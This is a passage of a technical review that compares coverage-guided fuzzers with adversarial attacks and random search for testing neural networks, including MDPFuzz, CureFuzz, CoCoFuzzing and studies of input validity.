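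They also looked at images from DeepXplore and from DeepTest, an earlier tool for testing steering networks. In many cases, the tools had turned a detailed driving scene completely white but kept its original steering angle as the correct answer. Nobody could steer from such an image, so a "failure" on it isn't evidence of a flaw in the network.

### Evenness of the predicted classes

The third outcome was how evenly a network's answers spread over the classes. Harel-Canada and colleagues used Pielou's evenness, a measure that ecologists apply to species:

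−Σ p_k × ln p_k / ln C

where p_k is the share of predictions for class k and C is the number of classes. The score is 1 when every class gets an equal share and 0 when one class gets everything.

In a separate MNIST experiment, they took 30 correctly classified images of each digit and altered them to raise neuron coverage. Coverage rose by about 40%, and 45% of the predictions became 8. The digit 8 already activated more neurons than any other digit, averaged over thresholds, so making an image look more like an 8 is an easy way to raise coverage. (They report an evenness of 0.26 for this set, which doesn't fit the formula. With 45% of the predictions in one class, the score can't fall below 0.30.)

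The example shows how a coverage goal can narrow a search it is supposed to broaden, but the test sets as a whole don't follow this pattern. Only 21 of the 64 correlations between coverage and evenness were negative, and the average correlation was positive for both attacks at every threshold.

The evenness measure may explain this. The original sets held equal numbers of each class, so an attack that fails leaves the predictions even. The three strongest correlations between coverage and attack success were −0.83, 0.76 and 0.75. In the same cases, the correlations between coverage and evenness had the opposite signs, at 0.79, −0.70 and −0.76. Evenness therefore seems to reflect how often the attack succeeded, although ResNet56 under the CW attack was an exception. Calculating evenness only for the failing images would have been more informative.

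### DeepHunter against FGSM and PGD

Yang and colleagues compared a mutation fuzzer with plain attacks. They repeated and extended a 2020 experiment by Yan and others, who had found PGD more effective than DeepHunter. Yang and colleagues used 13 combinations of network and dataset, drawn from MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and EuroSAT (satellite images), and tested five ways of generating inputs:

- FGSM
- PGD
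- DeepHunter with all its transformations
- DeepHunter with changes to pixel values only (contrast, brightness, noise and altered pixels)
- DeepHunter with translation, scaling, shearing, rotation and blurring only

The networks misclassified a significantly larger share of the inputs from the gradient methods (p < 0.001, so chance alone would rarely produce such a gap). The two restricted versions of DeepHunter didn't differ significantly (p = 0.45), so there was no sign that rotation or blur made the fuzzer less effective.

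They also tested whether failures that raise coverage are more useful than failures that don't. They collected both kinds with the same mutations, retrained networks on each, and compared the results on 11 measures of quality. None showed a significant difference, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. Like the experiment by Pavlitskaya and colleagues, this one used coverage to filter failures and found no benefit, although it could have missed a small one.

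### Failures that adversarial training doesn't repair

An apparent advantage of DeepHunter was that it found failures that adversarial training with the gradient methods didn't repair. Yang and colleagues did this training by retraining networks on images attacked by the gradient methods, with their correct labels, and the networks became less accurate on DeepHunter's images (p = 0.024). Retraining on DeepHunter's images didn't repair the failures that the gradient methods had found, either.

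Yan and others had suggested that the different perturbations explain this, since PGD changes pixel values and can't rotate or blur images. Yang and colleagues tested the idea with their restricted versions of DeepHunter and found that gradient-based training protected networks no better against changes to pixel values than against rotation, blur and the other transformations. They conclude that the two approaches uncover different defects even when both use the same kind of transformation.

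That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows, because the two methods change pixel values by different amounts. Yang and colleagues limited the attacks on CIFAR-10 to 16 steps out of 255 per pixel and those on SVHN to 8. DeepHunter's validity test, with the settings in MindSpore's code, lets every pixel change by up to 51 steps and a few pixels change by any amount. If Yang and colleagues used similar settings, brightening a whole CIFAR-10 image by 40 steps would be an ordinary mutation for DeepHunter but far outside the range PGD searches. Training a network to resist changes of up to 16 steps doesn't necessarily make it resist a change of 40.

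Retraining could also have caused part of the loss by making the networks less accurate in general. The retrained networks were less accurate on unaltered images too (p = 0.002), and DeepHunter makes its images by altering ordinary ones.

So a difference in perturbations explains the results at least as well as a difference in failures. To separate the two explanations, a tester could give PGD and DeepHunter the same allowed changes, retrain on the failures from one, and test on the failures from the other. Those changes could include rotation and blur, which standard attacks don't search over. PGD could use gradients for both, because a blurred pixel is a weighted average of its neighbours, and a tester can calculate how the loss changes with the angle of a rotation.

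Even if DeepHunter finds different kinds of failures from PGD, coverage guidance may not be the reason. Yang and colleagues didn't test an unguided fuzzer with the same mutations. It would also brighten, rotate and blur images, and adversarial training might fail to fix the failures it found too.

### The missing comparison at equal cost

Yang and colleagues compare the share of generated inputs that fail, but they don't set a common limit on time or passes through the network. A ten-step PGD attack takes at least as much computation as testing 20 mutants and produces at most one failing image. With the same computation, unguided mutation therefore finds more failing images if more than 5% of its mutants fail.

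With strong mutations, the failure rate can be well above that. In the CAGFuzz experiments, about 34% of the MNIST images altered with DeepHunter's transformations failed, so 20 mutants would yield nearly seven failures at that rate. But when changes are limited to a few steps per pixel, random noise seldom changes a label, while PGD often does.

The size of the change each method is allowed to make can even reverse their ranking by failures per image. In the same CAGFuzz experiments, only 8% of the MNIST images from FGSM failed, about a quarter of the rate for DeepHunter's transformations. Yang and colleagues found gradient methods ahead, but on MNIST they let FGSM change each pixel by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for one step. A fair comparison would fix both the computing time and the allowed changes, and include unguided mutation as well as a coverage-guided fuzzer.

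The total number of failures isn't the only reasonable aim. In *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing*, Wang, Choi and colleagues argue that testers want inputs that the network misclassifies, and should favour inputs likely to be misclassified over inputs that add diversity. On that view, gradient attacks have the right goal and coverage pursues it only indirectly, though Pei and colleagues' objection to raw failure counts still applies.

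### Where gradients don't work

Some failures provide no useful gradient for a search to follow. Not-a-number errors are the main example, because once one has occurred, the gradient is usually not a number either. TensorFuzz's success in finding these errors remains the best argument for coverage guidance.

Discrete inputs cause a different problem. Following the gradient might mean raising a character's code from 97 ("a") to 97.4, but no character has that code, and going all the way to 98 ("b") may have a quite different effect. Pei and colleagues round the gradient to whole numbers for discrete features, such as those of the PDF files and Android apps they tested. Rounding works best when neighbouring values have similar meanings, as with counts but not letters. A mutation fuzzer avoids the problem by trying valid replacements directly.

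Rounding inside a quantized network also blocks gradients. It usually erases a tiny change to a number, so the calculated gradient is zero almost everywhere. A tester who also has the original network can use its gradients to create images, then try them on the quantized copy.

Many deployed networks return only their outputs. Testers with this black-box access cannot compute gradients directly, nor can they measure neuron coverage or any other criterion that uses internal activations. This favours unguided mutation, or guidance from outputs alone like CoDoFuzz's, over fuzzers that record neuron activations. Yang and colleagues mention black-box attacks that query a network many times and use its outputs to estimate the information they need, such as a gradient. Those queries count towards the budget in any comparison with a fuzzer.

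## Evidence from control policies, code models and language models

Coverage guidance should suit systems that are slow to test, because measuring coverage then adds proportionally little time. Control policies, which choose an action for each state of their surroundings, can take far longer to test than image classifiers. Testing a driving policy, for example, means simulating a whole drive, which took about 12 seconds per test in *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021). If measuring coverage adds one second to such a test, guidance only has to make tests about 8% more productive to be worthwhile.

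### How MDPFuzz recognises an unfamiliar drive

MDPFuzz is a fuzzer for policies that act in a Markov decision process, a setting where the next state depends only on the current state and action. After each action, the policy receives a numerical reward, which might be high for following a route and low for a collision. The fuzzer observes the states and rewards but doesn't need access to the policy's neurons.

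MDPFuzz mutates only the starting state, such as the positions of the vehicles, because a change halfway through could produce an impossible sequence. A failure is a crash, such as a collision or a fall. An oracle that looks for changed outputs would work poorly here because policies often recover from an odd decision. Pang and colleagues forced the steering hard left or right in 1% of the frames of 1,000 simulated drives, and no car crashed. When they altered half the frames, 11.5% of the cars crashed.

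After filling its corpus with random starting states, the fuzzer repeats these steps:

1. Choose a starting state, favouring those where a small change has a large effect on the total reward.
2. Mutate it and run the policy.
3. If the policy crashes, save the mutant as a failure.
4. Otherwise, keep the mutant if its total reward is lower than its parent's, or if its sequence of states is unfamiliar.

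For step 4, MDPFuzz estimates the density of the sequence, which is low when the sequence is unlike earlier ones:

d = p(s₀) × Π p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ)

Here p(sₜ) is the density of a single state and p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the joint density of two consecutive states. Each fraction therefore estimates how typical it is for sₜ₊₁ to follow sₜ. The fuzzer estimates both densities with Gaussian mixture models, which describe data as a sum of bell-shaped distributions, and updates them when it finds an unfamiliar sequence.

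In an invented example, the first state of a sequence has density 0.5 and the next two steps have fractions of 0.2 and 0.3, so d is 0.03. A second sequence is the same except that its last fraction is 0.05, so its d is 0.005. With a threshold of 0.01, the fuzzer would count only the second sequence as new.

This takes about 0.25 seconds per sequence, however many sequences the fuzzer has seen. Comparing a new sequence with 3,000 stored ones, as TensorFuzz does with activations, took 157 seconds.

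Pang and colleagues fuzzed five policies for 12 hours each. Two drove cars in the simulator CARLA; one had learned from rewards (reinforcement learning) and the other from copying an expert (imitation learning). The other three controlled a two-legged robot (BipedalWalker), an aircraft collision-avoidance system (ACAS Xu), and a group of three agents that had to reach landmarks without colliding (Coop Navi).

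| Policy | Mutants tested | Crashes | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 3,477 | 162 | 4.7% |
| CARLA, imitation learning | 3,167 | 88 | 2.8% |
| BipedalWalker | 6,602 | 124 | 1.9% |
| ACAS Xu | 161,543 | 136 | 0.08% |
| Coop Navi | 531,200 | 81 | 0.02% |

They also ran the fuzzer without the density model and report that it found far fewer crashes. On ACAS Xu, the two versions found similar numbers of crashes for the first four hours. Then the version without the model ran out of seeds, while the full version found 37 more crashes. It isn't clear how a run could exhaust its seeds, since the published algorithm never removes any.

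The version without the density model was still guided, because it kept mutants that lowered the reward. A falling reward can show progress towards a crash, much as a shrinking margin shows progress towards a wrong label. The comparison therefore tests whether coverage helps a search that already measures progress.

### The replication

In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) first tried to reproduce these results with the original code. In Coop Navi, the code let each test overwrite the stored starting states, so the corpus filled with final states. In BipedalWalker, about 20% of the mutations changed nothing.

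The code for the fuzzer without coverage was missing for every system except BipedalWalker, where the fuzzer calculated coverage and ignored the result. Pang and colleagues suggested creating the missing versions in the same way. Mazouni and colleagues suspect that the original comparison used such versions. If so, the fuzzer without coverage spent time calculating coverage it didn't use.

Mazouni and colleagues fixed the faults, removed the unnecessary calculations, and ran each version three times. They kept the 12-hour limit except on CARLA, where they allowed 24 hours. The fuzzer without coverage found more failures on three of the four systems, and the full version found more on CARLA. On the other three, the fuzzer without coverage needed less than six hours to run as many tests as the full version ran in 12, so by the break-even rule, coverage had to make each test more than twice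 as productive. On CARLA, where the simulator took up more of the time, coverage had to make each test only 1.5 times as productive.

They then reimplemented both fuzzers from the published description and added three systems: Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and Taxi (carrying passengers across a grid). Each method, including random testing, had 5,000 tests per run, and the fuzzers' initial sampling counted towards this limit. They ran each method five times per system, or three times on CARLA.

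| System | Failures found without coverage, compared with MDPFuzz | MDPFuzz's total running time |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 175% more | more than doubled |
| CARLA | 33% more | little overhead |
| BipedalWalker, Coop Navi, Cart Pole, Taxi | no significant difference | more than doubled |
| Lunar Lander | about equal | more than doubled |

This is stronger evidence against the density model than the first experiment, because the fuzzer without coverage did at least as well with the same number of tests. Given equal time, it could have run more than twice as many tests on six of the seven systems. The 175% figure is less certain than it looks because the results on ACAS Xu varied widely between runs.

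Poor settings don't seem to explain the result. Mazouni and colleagues tried three thresholds and 20 combinations of the model's other two settings and found no configuration that justified using it. Most density values were either close to zero or extremely large, so the exact threshold hardly mattered. The formula makes such extremes likely because it multiplies together one fraction per step. Over a hundred steps, fractions of 0.9 multiply the density by about 0.00003, while fractions of 1.1 multiply it by about 14,000. A small error in the estimated densities can therefore change whether a long sequence counts as new.

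Both fuzzers found more failures than random testing on six of the seven systems. Random testing drew fresh starting states. This is a better baseline for policies than for image classifiers, since a random arrangement of cars can be a valid test. But the fuzzers' advantage may come from following the reward, from favouring sensitive seeds, or from building on earlier mutants. A third fuzzer that kept mutants at random would help separate these explanations.

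The exception was Lunar Lander, where a test is just two numbers, the horizontal and vertical force on the spacecraft at the start. Mazouni and colleagues tested four million evenly spaced pairs of starting forces and found that about 0.5% led to a failure. At that rate, 5,000 random tests would find about 25 failures. The failures were concentrated in certain regions, which should have helped a fuzzer that builds on promising inputs, but neither fuzzer beat random testing.

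Mazouni and colleagues recommend the simpler fuzzer over MDPFuzz's coverage model, but say more research is needed before extending this conclusion to coverage guidance in general.

### Curiosity instead of density

*Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents CureFuzz, which also rewards unfamiliar states but measures unfamiliarity differently. It uses two small networks, one with fixed random weights and another that is trained to predict the first one's output for every state the fuzzer reaches. A large prediction error suggests that the fuzzer has reached few similar states.

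For example, if the fixed network outputs (0.3, 0.7) and the learner predicts (0.1, 0.4), the squared error is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. After more training on similar states, the learner might predict (0.28, 0.69), which lowers the error to 0.0005. CureFuzz averages the errors over a sequence and keeps a mutant if the average exceeds a threshold. Like MDPFuzz, it also keeps mutants that lower the reward.

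He and colleagues compared CureFuzz with MDPFuzz and with G-Model, which creates scenarios with a generative model. They used the same five policies as Pang and colleagues, ran each method for 12 hours, and repeated each run five times. They also tested CureFuzz without the curiosity signal. The table shows the average number of crashes.

| Policy | MDPFuzz | G-Model | CureFuzz | CureFuzz without curiosity |
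|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 120 | 158 | 295 | 46 |
| CARLA, imitation learning | 86 | 113 | 181 | 53 |
| BipedalWalker | 126 | 281 | 658 | 367 |
| ACAS Xu | 183 | 138 | 268 | 46 |
| Coop Navi | 52 | 185 | 85 | 29 |

The lead over MDPFuzz is hard to interpret because He and colleagues used MDPFuzz's published code, which contains the faults that Mazouni and colleagues found. The last two columns are more informative. With equal time, curiosity multiplied the number of crashes by 1.8 to 6.4. It also took little computation. CureFuzz spent at most 0.011 seconds per test on its own calculations, compared with up to 0.985 seconds for MDPFuzz.

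This is some of the best evidence that rewarding novelty can help, but it conflicts with the replication. Both studies tested a fuzzer on ACAS Xu that was still guided by reward but no longer measured novelty. CureFuzz without curiosity found a quarter as many crashes as MDPFuzz, whereas the replication's fuzzer without coverage found 2.75 times as many as MDPFuzz.

The way CureFuzz chooses seeds may explain part of the difference. A seed's weight is

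e^(−αr) + e^(βi) + γr′

where r is the reward, i the curiosity score, and r′ a measure of how much a small change to the start alters the final state. The constants α, β and γ set the importance of each part. Because the reward is in an exponent, lowering αr by 5 makes the first term about 148 times as large. Without the curiosity term, the fuzzer may spend nearly all its time on a few low-reward seeds. If so, curiosity may help mainly by spreading the effort across more seeds, which a uniform random choice would also do. He and colleagues didn't test a random search or a version with uniform seed choice.

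Some of the extra crashes also repeat others. He and colleagues divided each dimension of the state space into 100 intervals and counted the grid cells that contained a crash. On ACAS Xu, curiosity multiplied the number of crashes by 5.8 but the number of occupied cells by only 2.2, from 7.8 to 17. On Coop Navi, nearly every crash fell in its own cell, so the grid could hardly detect any repetition.

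### Neuron coverage inside a policy

MDPFuzz and CureFuzz measure how unfamiliar the environment's states are, rather than the network's activations. *Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues, 2020) examined activations in two networks that played Mountain Car, a simple game of driving a weak car out of a valley. According to He and colleagues' summary, high neuron coverage did not go with high reward. An agent could also reach maximum coverage by exploring too much, including by taking actions that didn't help it earn reward.

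This suggests that high coverage is a poor sign of a good policy, but what matters for fuzzing is whether new activations lead to crashes. Pang and colleagues offer some evidence that crashes and activations are related. They found that states from crash sequences produced different activation patterns from normal states, and a detector based on these patterns scored at least 0.78 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. However, they split individual states at random between training and testing, so similar states from the same crash may have appeared in both. A car about to hit a fence may also produce unusual activations only because it is in an unusual position. In that case, the activations would change too late to help the fuzzer find the crash.

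### Programs as test inputs

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *CoCoFuzzing*, tested activation coverage on networks that read computer programs. One of their three models, NeuralCodeSum, writes a sentence describing a piece of Java code, while CODE2SEQ and CODE2VEC suggest a name for it. CoCoFuzzing alters the code without changing what it does, so the correct description or name should stay the same. It has ten mutations:

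- adding a variable that the program never uses
- adding and subtracting the same number
- adding zero to a number
- repeating an assignment
- inserting an unreachable block, in five versions (if, if-else, switch, for and while)
- renaming a variable

Even harmless additions can make a program look artificial. Wei and colleagues found that the code added by one mutation made up about 9% of the resulting program on average, and the code added by ten made up about 60%. They allowed at most three mutations per program, which kept the added code below 30%.

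At each step, the fuzzer tries all ten mutations and keeps the mutant that activates the most neurons not yet active for that program or its chosen ancestors. It doesn't compare the mutant with the rest of the corpus, so mutants of different programs may activate the same neurons. The search therefore favors large changes from the original program over states that the whole test has yet to reach.

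The unguided version applies three randomly chosen mutations in a row and keeps all three mutants. Wei and colleagues ran both versions on 1,000 programs per model. BLEU measures how closely a generated sentence matches a reference, and F1 measures how well the words in a suggested name match those in the real one. Lower scores mean the mutants did more damage. The last column shows results for the most damaging single mutation, applied once to every program without coverage guidance.

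| Model and score | Original | Unguided | Coverage-guided | Best single mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralCodeSum, BLEU | 40.82 | 8.59 | 6.20 | 6.02 (unreachable if) |
| CODE2SEQ, F1 | 71.16 | 63.36 | 55.46 | 58.65 (unreachable if-else) |
| CODE2VEC, F1 | 47.68 | 42.93 | 34.53 | 41.04 (unreachable while) |

The guided mutants did more damage to all three models, but the guided fuzzer could try 30 mutants per program, while the unguided one made three. A fairer baseline would also try ten mutants per step and keep the one that damaged the output most, which would need no stored activations.

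Much of the guided fuzzer's advantage may come from choosing disruptive mutations. On CODE2SEQ, unreachable if-else blocks activated about 55 new neurons on average, while adding zero activated 11. A fuzzer that counts new neurons will therefore tend to insert blocks. For NeuralCodeSum, inserting one unreachable if block did slightly more damage than the whole guided search. A tester could have found this mutation with a small trial and then used it without measuring coverage. On CODE2VEC, though, the guided search did much better than any single mutation, so the same shortcut might not have worked there. (The comparison with single mutations is approximate, because the guided results mix programs with one, two and three changes.)

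NeuralCodeSum's results may also reflect a problem with the experiment. Adding zero to a number cut its BLEU score to 8.84, almost as low as inserting a whole unreachable loop. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the model processing code as a single series of symbols, which makes it sensitive to added ones. But the mutation tool may also have changed the format of the code. If so, most of the fall would have little to do with the mutations themselves.

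Wei and colleagues also retrained the models with the mutants and tested them on unaltered programs.

| Model and score | Ordinary training data | With unguided mutants | With guided mutants |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralCodeSum, BLEU | 16.50 | 20.32 | 22.30 |
| CODE2SEQ, F1 | 22.98 | 23.16 | 25.01 |
| CODE2VEC, F1 | 11.54 | 15.13 | 15.48 |

Unguided mutants provided about two thirds of the gain for NeuralCodeSum and 91% of it for CODE2VEC, but 9% for CODE2SEQ. Wei and colleagues report one score per model and training set, with no measure of variation between runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

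### Language models

In TensorFuzz's experiment on a small character-level model, guidance appeared to have an advantage, but each method was run only once. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) compares coverage-guided mutation with random mutation. On text-generation tasks, random mutation lowered BLEU by 7.11%. Coverage-guided mutation lowered it by more, up to 10.65% when the fuzzer combined three strategies. The study also reports that guidance raised the share of failing inputs on classification tasks.

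The larger fall in BLEU could mean that guidance finds failures random mutation misses, as the study concludes. But the study also reports that guided mutations disrupt the meaning of the text more. If a mutation changes what a sentence means, the reference answer may no longer be correct, so a lower BLEU score doesn't necessarily show a fault in the model. People would need to check whether guided and unguided mutants preserve meaning equally often.

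Guidance was also slow on the generation tasks, taking about 2,146 seconds with neuron coverage and about 7,702 with the combined strategy. Random mutation should take no longer than the neuron coverage run to make the same number of mutants, so a tester could make at least 3.6 times as many random mutants in the time the combined strategy needs and keep the ones that lower BLEU most. Those mutants might lower BLEU by more than 10.65% on average, but the published comparison doesn't include such a baseline.

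## Whether the failures found are different, and whether they are real

Most comparisons of fuzzers count failing inputs. A fuzzer that finds fewer of them than random search can still be worth running if it finds failures that random search misses. A fuzzer can also find more only because many of its "failures" are images that nobody could classify.

### Ways to count distinct failures

Nobody can directly observe why a network misclassified an image, so researchers count something that they hope reflects the cause:

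- Original seeds: the number of starting images that led to at least one failure, as in *FuzzInsight*. Two failures from one photograph may have different causes, though, and failures from a hundred photographs may share one.
- Class pairs: the number of combinations of correct and predicted class, as Gupta and colleagues used. This takes almost no computation, but there may be several reasons why a classifier reads a 4 as a 9.
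- Clusters: the number of groups of similar failing images, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues used. The number depends on the image features and the clustering algorithm.
- Regions: the number of cells in a grid that contain a failure, as He and colleagues used for crashes. This works when a few numbers describe a test. With ten intervals per pixel, a 784-pixel image would need a grid of 10⁷⁸⁴ cells, and nearly every failure would have its own.

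Some studies instead use the average distance between failures, which can be misleading. If inputs run from 0 to 1, failures spread evenly over the range are about 0.33 apart on average. If half the failures are at 0 and half at 1, the average is about 0.5, although they cover only two points.

Studies may disagree partly because they measure variety differently. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, cite two conflicting results from tests of driving systems. Ebadi and colleagues measured average distance and found that a genetic algorithm produced more varied tests than random search. Humeniuk and colleagues used Jaccard similarity, a measure of overlap, and found the opposite.

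### A worked example

Suppose two searches test the same digit classifier for the same length of time. All the numbers are invented.

| Search | Failures | Original image | Correct and predicted digit | Change to the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | image 1 | 4, read as 9 | rotation by 20 to 25 degrees |
| A | 4 | image 2 | 4, read as 9 | rotation by 20 to 25 degrees |
| B | 1 | image 1 | 4, read as 9 | rotation by 20 to 25 degrees |
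| B | 1 | image 3 | 7, read as 1 | rotation by 10 to 15 degrees |
| B | 2 | image 4 | 3, read as 8 | blur |
| B | 1 | image 5 | 3, read as 8 | darkening |

Search A wins on the raw count and loses on every count of distinct failures.

| Count | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Failing images | 10 | 5 |
| Original seeds | 2 | 4 |
| Class pairs | 1 | 3 |
| Regions (kind and size of change) | 1 | 4 |

B also found the one weakness that A found. A's extra images might still be useful for retraining the classifier on rotated 4s, but the tester learns little from them about where else the classifier fails.

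The measures don't always give the same count. If a search finds failures from 100 different images of a 4, and the classifier labels them all as 9s, the search has found 100 distinct failures by seed but only one by class pair.

### Pareto search on a parking system and handwritten digits

Sorokin and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in a real experiment, published in a journal and then presented at ICST 2025, a software testing conference. They tested a digit classifier and an automated parking system, the latter in a simulator with a pedestrian crossing the car's path.

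Three numbers define each parking test: the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed, and when the pedestrian starts walking. The two danger scores are how near the car comes to the pedestrian and how fast the car is moving at that point. A test is Pareto-optimal if no other test does better on one score without doing worse on the other. For the digits, the scores are the classifier's margin and the digit's brightness.

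They compared random search with two algorithms that look for Pareto-optimal tests. NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm, combines and mutates the best tests found so far. OMOPSO moves a swarm of candidate tests through the input space towards good ones.

To learn where the parking system fails, Sorokin and colleagues ran a grid of 15,625 tests, which took about 43 hours. Under the loosest of their three definitions of a failure, 558 of these tests failed. They then measured how well each search had covered these known failures:

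CID(A, Z) = (1/|Z|) × Σ_{z ∈ Z} (distance from z to the nearest point in A)

Here Z is the set of known failures and A is the set of failures the search found. Lower values are better. Suppose each test is a single number and the known failures are at 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9. A search that finds five failures, at 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, scores 2.84 because it finds nothing near 8 or 9. A search that finds two failures, at 2 and 8, scores 0.6.

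The table shows the parking results, with 2,000 tests per run. The failure counts come from one run of each method under the loosest definition, and the distances are averages over ten runs.

| Method | Failures in one run | Distance, loosest definition | Distance, middle definition | Distance, strictest definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 89 | 0.073 | 0.171 | 0.272 |
| OMOPSO | 57 | 0.106 | 0.326 | 0.451 |
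| NSGA-II with diversity | 137 | 0.153 | 0.243 | 0.313 |
| NSGA-II | 429 | 0.231 | 0.338 | 0.438 |

NSGA-II found nearly five times as many failures as random search, but those failures lay close together, and NSGA-II's average distance was three times that of random search. Across both systems and all three definitions, random search covered the failures significantly better than NSGA-II in five of six comparisons and better than OMOPSO in all six.

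The version with diversity has a third score, which favours tests far from earlier ones. It also replaces the worst candidates in each generation with random ones, a step called repopulation. Together, these changes closed an average of 52.1% of the gap between NSGA-II and random search, but random search was still significantly better in four of the six comparisons. The experiment doesn't separate the two changes, so part of the improvement may come from adding random tests.

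Sorokin and colleagues argue that a Pareto search is bound to cover failures poorly because the best trade-offs between two scores form a curve, which can't fill a two-dimensional failing region. But this describes where the search ends up, and the experiment counted every failure found along the way, so coverage must also depend on how quickly the search narrows.

*TESTNAV* (2026) reports a better result for Pareto search. Its search looks for combinations of changes that damage a model's performance while keeping the input close to the original. In one experiment, it scored 0.704, compared with 0.510 for random search, on a measure based on the share of the best trade-offs recovered. This doesn't conflict with the parking results, because the goal here was to find the trade-off curve itself.

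### What the Pareto results imply for coverage guidance

The experiment shows that a search can find the most failures and still leave much of the failing region unexplored. NSGA-II and OMOPSO follow scores related to failure rather than neuron coverage, so the experiment can't show that a coverage-guided fuzzer would have this weakness. A fuzzer guided by the classifier's margin, an obvious alternative to coverage guidance, could have it too.

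The improvement from the diversity score is mildly encouraging for coverage guidance, which also favours novelty. But the score measured distance between inputs, not activations, and NSGA-II never beat random search even with it.

The conditions also suited random search. With three inputs, 2,000 random tests are about as dense as a grid with 12 or 13 values per input. The digit tests seem to have had three inputs too, since a grid with ten values per input came to 1,000 tests. Between 18% and 27% of those tests failed. Random search would cover the failing region much less thoroughly if a test had hundreds of inputs or if failures were very rare.

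### How unreadable images become failures

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) call an image valid if a person who knows the subject can confidently assign it to one of the classes, even if it doesn't look realistic.

An ordinary digit classifier has no output for "not a digit". If a fuzzer mutates a 5 until nobody can read it, the classifier still outputs one of the ten digits, and the oracle counts a failure if that digit isn't 5. A mutation can also turn the 5 into a clear 6. If the classifier then outputs 6, it is correct, but the oracle still counts a failure.

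Such false failures can reverse a comparison between fuzzers. Suppose two fuzzers each make 1,000 mutants. The first makes 100 unreadable images, 90 of which count as failures, and 900 readable images, 5% of which fail. The second makes only readable images, and 8% of them fail. The first fuzzer reports 135 failures and the second reports 80, but only 45 of the first fuzzer's failures are real.

Counting distinct failures doesn't remove this problem and may make it worse. A classifier might give unreadable images almost any label, so a few dozen of them can add many new class pairs. These images may also form extra clusters or land in regions of the input space that no readable image reaches.

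### The share of invalid inputs by tool

In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) checked validity automatically with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its training images and usually reconstructs unfamiliar images less well. They set the validity cutoff for MNIST by comparing digits with pictures of clothing, which a digit classifier should never receive.

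They tested DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, a tool that combines ordinary runs of the network with symbolic analysis, on eight digit classifiers. Half of the classifiers used MNIST and half used SVHN. On average, 42% of the generated images were invalid:

- DeepConcolic: all of them.
- DLFuzz: 36% to 46% on three of the MNIST classifiers, less than 1% on the fourth, and 9% to 20% on SVHN.
- DeepXplore: more than 90% on every MNIST classifier when it covered part of the image with a patch, but less than 1% when it altered small squares.

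Riccio and Tonella also had people judge images that five tools had made to fool a classifier, 100 per tool for MNIST and SVHN and 20 for ImageNet. They assigned two people to each image and discarded the images on which the two disagreed. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of images that people could classify, and the second is the share of those that had kept their original label.

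| Tool | Coverage goal | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | neuron coverage | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | neuron coverage | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | surprise coverage (optional) | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | none | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | none | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | not tested |

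Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter images through a generative network, while DeepJanus redraws the outline of a digit. Multiplying the two figures gives a rough estimate of the share of failures that are real: about 75% for DeepXplore on MNIST and 8% for Sinvad on SVHN. The SVHN figures are less certain because the two judges disagreed on 24% to 32% of each tool's images.

### Whether coverage guidance raises that share

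Neither study ran a tool with its coverage goal switched off, so neither tested this directly. The table shows no clear pattern. DLFuzz and DeepXplore both aim for neuron coverage, yet DLFuzz had or tied for the highest share of valid images on every dataset, while DeepXplore had the lowest on MNIST.

The kind of change made to an input seems to affect validity more than the coverage goal does, since DeepXplore's share of invalid inputs ranged from under 1% to over 90% depending on the transformation. Riccio and Tonella point to its lighting change, which turned some digits almost entirely white or black. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that higher coverage went with less natural images, which is still the most direct evidence of harm. Their evidence comes from gradient-based searches, and neither of the validity studies tested TensorFuzz or DeepHunter.

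Coverage guidance may plausibly push mutation fuzzers toward unreadable images too. An unreadable image differs from the training data, so it is more likely to produce unfamiliar activations, and the fuzzer may then keep it and mutate it further. This effect can grow during a run because readable images eventually stop producing new activations.

Suppose one mutant in ten is unreadable. Early in the run, 50% of readable mutants and 60% of unreadable ones raise coverage, so about 12% of the kept mutants are unreadable. Later, only 1% of readable mutants raise coverage, compared with 20% of unreadable ones, and 69% of newly kept mutants are unreadable. (DeepHunter has some protection, since it never keeps a mutant whose label has changed.)

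The coverage measurements by Dola and colleagues partly support this reasoning. On the four MNIST classifiers, DeepXplore's invalid images reached 1.8% to 3.4% of the boundary regions. Its valid images reached 0.2% on one classifier and none on the others. But on two of the four SVHN classifiers, the valid images reached more regions than the invalid ones.

These comparisons also use image sets of different sizes. In Dola and colleagues' test of one MNIST classifier, the first 100 valid DeepXplore images activated 36 of its 52 neurons, the first 100 invalid images activated 35, and the two sets together activated 42. Adding invalid images can therefore raise a coverage score, but adding another 100 valid images might have raised it too.

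### Filters and realistic changes

Testers can limit the problem by filtering out invalid images or by allowing only changes that should be harmless.

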